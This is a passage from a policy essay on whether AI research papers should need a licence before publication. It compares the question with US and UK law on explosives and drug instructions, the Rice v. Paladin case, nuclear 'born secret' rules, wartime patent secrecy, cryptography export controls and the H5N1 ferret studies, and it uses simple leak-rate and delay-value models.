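If the inspectors did come because of the book, the DEA used a licence for materials to punish an author. A government that licensed only AI chips, or access to powerful models, could likewise punish a researcher whose papers it disliked.

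### Teaching with criminal intent

US law makes it a crime to deal in explosives without a licence (TRAC, *18 USC Sec. 842*), but teaching people how to make them requires no licence. Under subsection (p) of the same section, which Congress added in 1999, teaching is a crime only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to someone they know intends to use it that way. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

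The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how Congress arrived at this wording. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing anyone who spread such information while intending or knowing that it would be used for a crime. Read broadly, her proposal might have covered someone who wrote a popular manual and felt sure that some reader would misuse it.

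Congress dropped the proposal and asked the Justice Department for a study. The department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed bomb-making instructions in books and on the internet, and that criminals had apparently used them. But it warned that the First Amendment would severely limit any indiscriminate ban. It recommended that people who share instructions without intending a crime should be guilty only if they know that a particular recipient intends one, and Congress followed this advice.

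This narrowing protects people who publish openly, because they know almost nothing about their individual readers. Subsection (p) covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as bombs. Even someone who published instructions for a biological weapon would commit this offence only if he had a criminal purpose or knew of a recipient's criminal plans. Other laws, such as the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons, might still apply. A similar law for AI would let the postdoc post her training method but would punish someone who emailed instructions for removing a model's safeguards to a man who had said he wanted to use the model in a violent attack.

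Congress was cautious because of *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court protected advocacy of crime unless the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A manual on a website will rarely meet that test, since its reader may do nothing for years. But teaching particular listeners to commit particular crimes is close to helping with the crime itself, and lower courts have allowed people to be punished for it in cases involving tax fraud, drug-making and building bombs for an expected riot.

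Prosecutors seem to use subsection (p) rarely. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, counts 12 convictions under all of section 842 in the 2026 fiscal year up to June, and that number can include people who dealt in explosives without a licence.

### The drug version that failed

Feinstein and Senator Orrin Hatch then tried to do the same for drugs in the Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act. *Proposed anti-drug law threatens freedom*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper Minnesota Daily, says the Senate passed the bill unanimously and quotes a press release from Feinstein's office saying that it "bans the dissemination of drug 'recipes'". The press release overstated the ban, because Section 205, as the Senate passed it, copied most of its wording from the explosives law and also required criminal intent or knowledge. The main difference was that the drug version covered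 information meant for any federal crime, including non-violent ones.

In the *Sign-on Letter to the House on the "Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 1999"* (2000), the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups objected that prosecutors would use people's lawful opinions as evidence of their intent. For example, if someone argued for legalising drugs and also posted advice on growing marijuana for patients in a state that allowed it, prosecutors might use the argument as evidence that the advice was meant to help people break federal law. The groups also thought the bill was too vague because it covered information that related even "in part" to making a drug, and they asked whether a teacher could get into trouble for explaining how to use a Bunsen burner. Finally, they pointed out that information about making methamphetamine had been public since about 1925.

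The objection about vagueness applies equally to the explosives law, which has the same phrase. The objection about intent is stronger against the drug bill, because many people argue openly for changing drug laws and very few argue for bombing. A licensing office for AI papers would not have to prove intent, but this means it could stop an author who meant no harm.

In July 2000 the House Judiciary Committee voted 15–12 to strike section 205, on an amendment from Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Bob Barr, a Republican. In its report, *Methamphetamine and Club Drug Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000* (2000), the committee complained of "countless Internet web sites" that explained how to make methamphetamine. But its version of the bill tightened controls on ingredients instead. For certain medicines used to make the drug, it cut the size of a sale that would trigger federal controls from 24 grams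 to 9.

### A publisher's liability

A publisher can also face a lawsuit after a reader commits a crime. Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's ex-wife and their eight-year-old son so that he would receive $2 million from a settlement for the boy's injuries. Perry prepared using *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

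According to Oxford University Press' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Paladin agreed for the purposes of the case that it had intended the book as a training manual for professional murderers, but argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge accepted this argument and dismissed the suit. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). It distinguished abstract teaching that violence is right, which the First Amendment protects, from preparing someone to commit it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, the court held that the book prepared readers to commit violence, so the First Amendment didn't prevent a civil suit.

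The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The case never reached a jury because Paladin's insurer decided not to risk one, according to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* by IBPA, a publishers' trade association. Paladin withdrew the book.

The ruling supports controlling publication less than the outcome suggests. Few publishers will admit that they meant to train murderers, and without that admission the families would have had to prove intent. The postdoc could truthfully say that she wrote for researchers who wanted to save money. Still, an insurer's fear of a lawsuit was enough to take a book off the market without an official ban. Universities and preprint servers might become just as cautious if courts let victims of AI crime sue them.

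### Section 58 and the reader's excuse

British law puts much more of the burden on readers. Under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, it is an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, viewing such material online has also been an offence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the reader planned to use it.

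The accused can argue that he had a reasonable excuse. Under the *Terrorism Act 2000*, reasonable excuses include having no reason to think that the document contained such information, and having the document for journalism or academic research. A court may accept other excuses.

A lecturer can therefore lawfully have a file that it would be a crime for her neighbour to have. The court has to consider much the same things as an authority that licenses strong peroxide, including who the person is and whether he has a real need. Section 58 comes closest of these laws to testing whether a reader is fit to have the information. It also covers material that Britain can't keep off foreign websites, because the reader is in Britain even if the publisher isn't.

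An applicant for a peroxide licence gets a yes or no before he buys anything, but section 58 doesn't set up an office that a reader can ask beforehand. A curious person has to guess whether his excuse is good enough, and he may find out only if the police charge him. Guessing right is easiest for people with a university post or a press card and hardest for honest amateurs.

The approach suits information with few innocent uses, such as a bomb manual, because it's reasonable to ask people why they have it. If the law treated the postdoc's paper the same way, thousands of engineers would need an excuse to read it, even though nearly all of them would be reading it for the same legitimate reason.

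### Whether a scarce material makes free instructions safe

Governments control drugs and explosives before anyone may handle them. Even a quarry company that uses explosives lawfully must hold a permit, under the definitions in the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2013) edition of the US Code. Instructions are mostly free to publish, and the courts deal afterwards with people who meant to help a crime or, in Britain, can't explain why they have the instructions. None of these laws requires an official to review manuscripts before publication. If governments treated AI research the same way, they would license something other than research papers.

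An advocate of licensing can reply that freely available instructions are tolerable only because readers need something scarce to do harm with them. Someone who has read a bomb manual still has to get the ingredients, and a seller may refuse or report him. If reading the manual were enough to set off a bomb, few people would want it in a public library. The closest equivalent to those ingredients in AI is computing power. On this argument, a government that doesn't control computing power can't cite drug and explosives law as a reason to leave papers unrestricted.

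The reply explains the explosives cases fairly well, but it doesn't fit methamphetamine. The House Judiciary Committee said that criminals could make the drug from easily obtained legal chemicals. Companies that distribute the main ingredients had needed a yearly permit since 1996, and the committee credited that year's law with keeping a significant quantity away from drug-makers. Yet the authorities seized 7,316 methamphetamine laboratories in the 1999 fiscal year, up from 218 in 1993. Some of that increase may reflect harder searching, but drug-makers were clearly still getting the ingredients. The committee still rejected the ban on instructions. *Hit Man* fits even less well, because a murderer doesn't need any rare ingredient, and Paladin never had to ask permission to sell the book.

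So American law tolerates freely available instructions even where the material is easy to get, partly because of the First Amendment and partly because the instructions were often already public. The scale of the damage probably matters too, since one drug laboratory or one hired killer can do terrible harm, but only to a limited number of people. These precedents are less reassuring if a single AI paper could contribute to a catastrophe.

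Computing power resembles explosives in that it depends on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and nobody can copy from a website. Many advances in AI methods took little computing power to discover, but applying them to the largest models takes a great deal. A permit system for chips could therefore help regulators detect the dangerous use of a method even if they missed its discovery.

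The comparison with explosives is weaker in another respect. A stick of dynamite explodes only once, so an inspector who finds the right number in the store knows that nobody has used any. Chips can train a forbidden model and still be there afterward, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Explosives permits also rest on the assumption that permit holders can be trusted and that the danger comes from theft or sales to the wrong people. That assumption works for AI if the fear is of fraudsters and terrorists, but the need for computing power doesn't stop the companies and governments that already own the most chips.

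The postdoc's paper would also weaken a permit system for chips, just as it would weaken the draft treaty's limit on training runs. If the government required a permit for more than 10,000 chips, it would have to lower the threshold to about 3,300 to catch the same training runs, and more universities and small companies would then need permits. A chemist who showed how to make an explosive without its controlled ingredient would cause the same problem. But explosives law mostly deals with recipes that still require the controlled ingredients, whereas research on efficient training aims to reduce the need for computing power.

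This is the best part of the licensing side's reply, though it matters only to a government that limits computing power. Such a government has to weigh lowering the limit from time to time against reviewing every paper on efficient training.

Computing power offers much less protection when a paper explains how to remove a model's safeguards. Training a powerful model takes thousands of chips, but someone who downloads a finished one needs only enough to modify and run it. For a small model, an ordinary gaming computer could be enough, and no government could sensibly license those.

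## Where the comparison fails for information that can be copied

Much of what a drug or explosives licence achieves depends on a physical good being in only one place at a time. A pharmacist who sells a bottle of morphine no longer has it. A licence for papers could not rely on this, because a postdoc who emails her paper to a colleague still has a copy.

### What copying takes away from a licence

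Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Ideas are non-rival, which makes their theft hard to notice. A quarry can see when a crate of explosives is missing and has every reason to call the police. If someone copies a file from a licensed reader's laptop, the reader still has the file and may never know. A duty to report losses, like the European one for bomb ingredients, would therefore achieve little for papers.

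Because copying information leaves no less of it for others, wrongly refusing an honest applicant is also more wasteful than it is with physical goods. A shop that turns away an honest buyer of strong peroxide can sell the bottle to someone else, but a licensing office that turns away an honest engineer doesn't free up a copy for anyone. The public gains only a slightly smaller chance of a leak.

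Inspectors can count a pharmacy's stock to find out whether any is missing, but counting the copies of the postdoc's draft in her laboratory would not show whether anyone had sent one abroad. The office could log every download and give each reader a slightly different wording so that it could trace a leaked file. That might deter people from forwarding the paper, but not from explaining the method to others.

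Nobody can recall a published paper the way a regulator can recall a drug. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes the same problem for model weights. A developer that releases them permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. This is a good reason to review a dangerous result before publication. It also means that the office must keep the result secret indefinitely, because after one leak it has nothing left to protect. The damage from a leak does fade in time, since few people will want an old training method once better ones exist.

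Screening readers cannot prevent independent discovery. A person cannot obtain morphine tablets by reasoning alone, but another researcher could work out the postdoc's method that way without any licensed reader breaking a promise. The office could forbid her to publish if she lived in the same country, but it could not stop a researcher in Hangzhou. Someone might also get a withheld training method from an AI model by describing the problem the method solves. According to an article on the legal website Just Security, today's most advanced models can probably generate technical information that US export law controls, whether or not anyone restricts their weights.

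### How long a group of readers keeps a secret

A stolen crate of pills supplies some buyers and then runs out, whereas one leaked paper can supply everyone. Suppose an office licenses 1,000 readers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the paper through malice, carelessness or a hacked laptop. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks it in the first year is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

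or about 37%. With 100 readers it is about 90%. After five years it is 61% for the 100 readers and under 1% for the 1,000.

Pharmacies with the same failure rate would cause much less trouble. About one in 1,000 would divert drugs each year, and the other 999 would still have theirs locked up. A drug regulator can accept that rate, and would probably be pleased with it.

The 0.1% leak rate is made up, and nobody knows the real one. But the arithmetic is the same as in Conjecture's need-to-know rule, and adding readers quickly offsets whatever reliability the office can gain by vetting them. To have the same 90% chance of no leak with 1,000 readers as with 100, the office would have to find people ten times as reliable. In the earlier example, it checked 100,000 would-be readers and approved about 95,000. At the same leak rate, the first leak would come after about four days on average.

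So an office can't share the postdoc's method with most of the engineers who have a use for it and still expect it to stay secret for years. Assuming that leaks are independent makes the small group look somewhat safer than it is, because a break-in at the office could expose the paper no matter how few people were allowed to read it.

### What a few months are worth

If leaks or rediscovery will end the secrecy sooner or later, a licence can only delay publication. The value of a delay can be written as

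value = (h − b) × d − c,

where *h* is the harm that public availability would do each month, *b* is the benefit it would bring each month, *d* is the number of months gained, and *c* is the fixed cost of running the system. All of these except *d* have to be in the same units, which could be money or anything else people are willing to compare.

If *h* = 5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 6, a four-month delay is worth (5 − 3) × 4 − 6 = +2. A two-month delay is worth −2, so the public would have been better off without the system. A three-month delay breaks even.

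Leaks shorten the delay. Suppose another group will publish the same result in four months, and 1,000 licensed readers leak at the rate above. The expected delay is then about 3.4 months, and the value of the system drops from +2 to +0.8. With 100 readers, the value stays near +1.9.

If the benefit is larger than the harm, a longer delay makes things worse. People disagree about which is larger for the postdoc's paper, and the formula can't settle that. It does suggest that a refusal should expire once another group has published the method, because blocking her paper after that protects nobody and denies her credit.

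### How long the delay lasts

The best-known test of how long an AI method stays secret began in September 2024, when OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the details of the training to itself. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several tests, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

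The four-month gap understates how long the secret lasted, because OpenAI must have had its method before September. But the announcement revealed what kind of training had worked, which would have helped rivals search for the method. Models that score equally on tests may also differ in usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that newer open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

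Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and AISI have both measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates. AISI has published its own figures, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives one based on other people's data.

| Date | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
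| December 2025 | AISI | General capability | 4–8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The May figure is an average since January, so individual models can be further behind. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a lower score than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old.

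AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulations because it has fewer of them. In 2025 it measured a lag of six to ten months, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure is for the newer GLM-5.3 on different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has since widened. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

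The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sounds less worried. It agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but found it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because a few months make a large difference when the leading models are improving quickly.

All these estimates measure models, not papers. The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so the lags show roughly how long rich and skilled rivals take to match a result when nobody tells them how. A rival can do that with a different method, with more chips, or by training on the leading model's answers, and the original method may remain secret long after. The postdoc's idea might therefore stay hidden for years if nobody else is working on the problem, or for a few weeks if three other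 groups are running the same experiment this month.

With the invented values of *h*, *b* and *c*, a delay of three months has a value of 0, four months +2 and seven months +8. The published estimates cover that whole range, so an official who used them to decide about a single paper would mostly be guessing.

### What a leaked paper leaves out

Advocates of licensing can answer that a leak doesn't supply everyone, because reading a paper isn't enough to use it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed British scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found that none had managed it from written instructions alone, and that everyone who succeeded had needed contact with someone whose laser already worked. Machine learning involves similar know-how, such as which settings to try first and how to tell a failing training run from a slow one.

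The need for know-how supports licensing less than it seems to. If readers can't use a paper without its author's help, a leak does less damage, but publication does too, so there is less reason to restrict the paper. The groups that could use a description alone, such as DeepSeek, are also the most likely to find the method on their own.

Know-how also moves when people change jobs. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. A government that tried to keep know-how from foreigners would have to keep it from many of the people who developed it.

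Computing power is a better barrier, at least for training methods, because only a fairly short list of companies and governments, plus a larger number of universities, have enough of it to use a leaked method. It does much less to limit the use of leaked weights. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model didn't get as far.

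### Using the delay to prepare

A delay can also reduce the harm that comes after it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good models. In the formula, this makes *h* lower once the delay ends, an effect the simple version leaves out.

Withholding information to give defenders time depends on their finishing before it gets out, which can be difficult. Programmers at open-source projects often publish a repair in the project's code before users receive the update, and attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs to the Firefox web browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim.

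Nobody could write a patch for the postdoc's method, but a government that limited the size of training runs could use the months of an embargo to lower its limit before other developers learned how to get more from the same chips. This is a decent argument for a short embargo if the government wants such a limit and would use the time.

### When the harm is extreme

A licence can still be worth having even if the information leaks, provided the harm is large enough. If *b* stays at 3 and *c* at 6, but *h* rises from 5 to 500, the break-even delay drops from three months to about nine hours. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that governments may restrict research when the likelihood of catastrophe is "non-negligible".

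An article in Just Security about open-source models objects that attempts to limit access to public information would probably be "porous and ineffective". A porous barrier may be ineffective against an ordinary danger, but if the danger is extreme, even a barrier that lasts a week could be worth the trouble. Extreme danger also justifies sharing the information with far fewer people. At the leak rate used above, ten readers would have a 99% chance of keeping it secret for a year.

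But the formula assumes that harm builds up month by month, as it does with fraud. A pandemic or the loss of control of an AI system would be a single event. If it would happen soon after publication regardless of the date, a four-month delay only postpones it by four months, and most of the delay's value must come from what people do in the meantime. Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and four months of preparation lower its probability from 10% to 8%. The delay then prevents 20 units of harm on average, well above a fixed cost of 6. If nobody prepares, the delay prevents almost no harm, even if the disaster would be much worse.

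The delay strengthens the case for restricting a recipe for a virus more than the case for restricting the postdoc's paper, because laboratories could use the time to develop a vaccine. Anyone who assigns her paper a very large *h* should be able to explain how people would use the extra months.

### Export controls on digital goods

In June 2026, the United States banned foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of named companies and agencies use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls a few days after that.

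In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, Graylin and Rosenwasser see the reversal as a sign of how hard it was to keep up the ban while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. They point out that the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Z.ai must have trained the model before it knew about the ban, so the release is a fair example of independent development.

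The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. According to CAISI, people who switched to GLM-5.2 got a noticeably worse model for cyber tasks. The government also lifted the order only after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, so it may have got some of what it wanted. "Comparable" better describes the particular behaviour that had alarmed officials. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that Anthropic said this behaviour was widely available from other models.

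Export controls on software and data have historically "fared far worse" than controls on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*. Export rules cover separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, which Hoefer says is part of the difficulty with AI. The rules can deal with someone who sends a file or dataset abroad, but they fit awkwardly when a model stays on an American server and answers questions from anywhere.

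Export rules are clearer for files, which fit the legal categories well, than for hosted models, which fit them badly. But a government can enforce its controls better on hosted models, because a company such as Anthropic could turn one off in an evening, while nobody can get a file back once it has been exported.

Several of the 2026 analyses still see a use for export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks that export controls can work "at the right chokepoints". According to a third article in Just Security, one such chokepoint is the machines that make advanced chips, where controls still impose real costs and delays and may gain time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects people to get round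 any single point of control and suggests several layers, including thresholds on computing power and limits on who can run a model.

Graylin and Rosenwasser are more sceptical, saying that three years of tighter chip controls didn't give the United States a lasting lead and that China's laboratories narrowed the gap. But they can't observe how close those laboratories would have come with all the chips they wanted. They also blame the controls for pushing Chinese companies to build cheap open models. Those models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in late 2024, and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Price alone might explain much of that rise, judging by AISI's figure of $1.19.

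They do identify a cost that the formula's fixed *c* misses. When a government shows that it can cut off a service overnight, foreign customers start looking for one it can't cut off, so the power loses value the more it is used. A licence for papers might have a similar effect. If American researchers needed permission to publish and others didn't, ambitious students might go where they could publish without it.

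A paper doesn't have to pass through any of the places where these analysts expect controls to work. The postdoc's method doesn't need a factory to make it or a server to keep it running, so a government that wanted to stop it would have to act before she posted it.

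## When publication has needed permission in nuclear physics, cryptography and virology

Governments have sometimes required even researchers who had never seen a state secret to get permission before publishing. These rules worked best where few people could do the research and using the results required something scarce. They worked worst in cryptography, where readers needed only a computer to use the results, which businesses badly wanted.

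### Nuclear secrets that nobody stole

Before the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, American scientists studying fission voluntarily limited what they published because their work might lead to a weapon, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Congress kept the project's strict controls on information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy, according to the Federation.

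The controls cover "Restricted Data", meaning all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, or using that material to generate energy. Such information is secret by default and stays in this category until the government takes it out, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, explained that the government has to show only that the information fits the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The government needn't show that an official had ever marked the information secret or that anyone had leaked it.

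Officials have used this power on private companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a former head of classification at the Department of Energy recalled that officials applied it to some of KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology in the early 1970s. The Federation also reports that the government last used it on privately generated information in 2001, for SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers.

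The best-known court case is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his account. He and his editor thought that citizens needed such facts to debate nuclear policy. The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to stop them. Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction, although he believed it would be the first of its kind in American history.

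Warren thought the article might save a medium-sized country from wasting years on ideas that don't work. His example was a group of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an important part of the chain reaction out of their equation, an error no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He didn't think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because that takes heavy industry and a team of resourceful scientists.

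Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, an error that could later be corrected, while wrongly letting it publish might help to cause a nuclear war. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him on the danger, but decided that they would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had. In June, after a closed hearing in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he refused the magazine's request to lift the injunction.

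In September 1979 a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the hydrogen bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The Justice Department gave up its effort to block publication a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in October with a single word (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court decided whether the injunction had been lawful. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

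The injunction delayed the article by about six months and failed to stop an amateur from publishing similar information. Nuclear secrecy as a whole may have been more effective. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test. But secrecy doesn't fully explain this, because a country also needed reactors, special materials and a large industry to build the bomb.

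### Eleven thousand secret patents

One magazine article can't show how secrecy affects research in general. The Second World War provides much better evidence, because the US Patent Office barred thousands of inventors from disclosing their inventions and then lifted nearly all of the restrictions at once.

An inventor who wants a patent normally has to explain the invention to the public. In July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, describes how patent examiners picked out defence-related applications and sent them to reviewers from four agencies, including the War Department and the government's wartime research office. If any one of the four recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order. The inventor couldn't appeal,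 and from 1941 could go to prison for two years for disobeying.

The most cautious of the four agencies decided whether an invention stayed secret, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If each agency had wrongly flagged 10% of harmless inventions, and their mistakes were independent, about 34% of harmless inventions would have stayed secret. All four agencies had to agree to lift a secrecy order early.

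By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications. In the most sensitive fields, such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the share rose above half at the height of the war. Nearly all the orders ended on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

To find out whether the orders had kept the inventions secret, Gross looked for words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. He found 1,143, nearly 100 of which came from secret patents. He then counted how often these words appeared in the text of other patents and in the books that Google has scanned. Before 1945, the words from secret patents appeared no more often than the other new words, but their use jumped once the orders ended. In the books, Gross found no such jump for words from patents that the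 reviewers had considered but left open.

This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print. It shows little about whether spies obtained them, because spying wouldn't appear in citations, and Soviet agents learned a great deal about the atomic bomb during the same years. The government was also keeping much of its own research secret at the time, so the patent orders may not fully explain the result.

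Measuring the harm from secrecy was harder, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. In a simple comparison, secrecy would therefore have appeared to increase an invention's influence.

Because the orders ended together, an inventor who applied in 1940 might have had to keep quiet for five years, while one who applied in spring 1945 waited only months. Gross used this difference by comparing secret patents with open ones from the same field and year and checking how the gap changed with the filing date. Among inventors without contracts from the wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than those filed in 1940. The missing citations were mostly from inventions three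 or four years later, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but didn't suppress the ideas permanently. Gross found no such effect for the research office's contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers they vouched for.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. A company was more likely to have stopped patenting in a field after the war if the government had made a larger share of its wartime patents in that field secret. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts this is the main explanation, because large companies would then have reacted more.

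He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

If the results carry over to AI, a licensing office would do the most harm to people like the postdoc. A large laboratory could use a secret method in its own products, but she has none and needs other people to build on her work.

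The wartime system also proved hard to end. A 1951 law limited each new secrecy order to one year unless it was renewed, and let inventors appeal. But an emergency clause let orders continue without review until 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). No court had ever examined whether an order was appropriate. In one case, the Air Force declassified radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975. Inventors could claim compensation, but since 1945 they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, roughly one for every thousand orders. The government still issues secrecy orders, but far less often. Gross counts 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000.

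### Cryptographers and the NSA

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, did most of the country's advanced research on codes. Then university researchers began to publish, including the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, warned in 1979 that foreign governments could use such work to improve their codes.

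The NSA had little power to stop cryptographers from publishing their work. Its director, Bobby Inman, said he knew of no legal limits on publishing privately developed cryptography within the United States. He could request secrecy orders on inventions, but only if the inventor applied for a patent. One order in 1978 covered a device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. The NSA backed down after finding that the material was already public. It also got an order on a device for scrambling radio conversations. The reviewers disagreed about that device, and Inman chose secrecy, saying that "we should err on the side of national security".

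Research grants gave the NSA another possible means of controlling publication. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it would pay only for the part of his proposal that didn't interest the NSA. The next day Inman phoned to say that the NSA wanted to fund the research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, Adleman didn't want the money because he feared that the NSA might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

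The two sides reached a compromise in 1981, when a study group of academics and officials recommended voluntary review. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement was much less restrictive than a licence, but it depended on goodwill and didn't cover researchers abroad.

US export law classed encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In 1993 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, that his paper and code both fell under the arms rules. After he sued in 1995, the department said it had meant only the code.

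A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that year that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. (How American courts would now treat a licence for AI papers is a separate matter.)

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, objected to the same rules. In draft court papers posted by EFF, he asked a judge to stop the government from requiring him and his students to get approval before disclosing unclassified information about cryptography. In 1997, officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence to send the code electronically.

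That was an early attempt to restrict files but not papers. It failed when supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. The same method would work for the postdoc's code but not for the weights of a large model, since 100 billion numbers, at 1,000 to a page, would fill 100 million pages.

By the late 1990s, banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies increasingly objected to rules that made them sell weaker versions abroad. In January 2000, the US government dropped most of the restrictions. People could then post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use export-grade encryption from the 1990s, which by then was easy to break.

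### The ferret papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model of human flu. Ordinary H5N1 rarely infects people, but about half of the recorded patients have died. Evans and colleagues cite estimates that an equally deadly strain that spread easily between people could kill at least 20 million, though they note that the laboratory strains were less deadly to ferrets.

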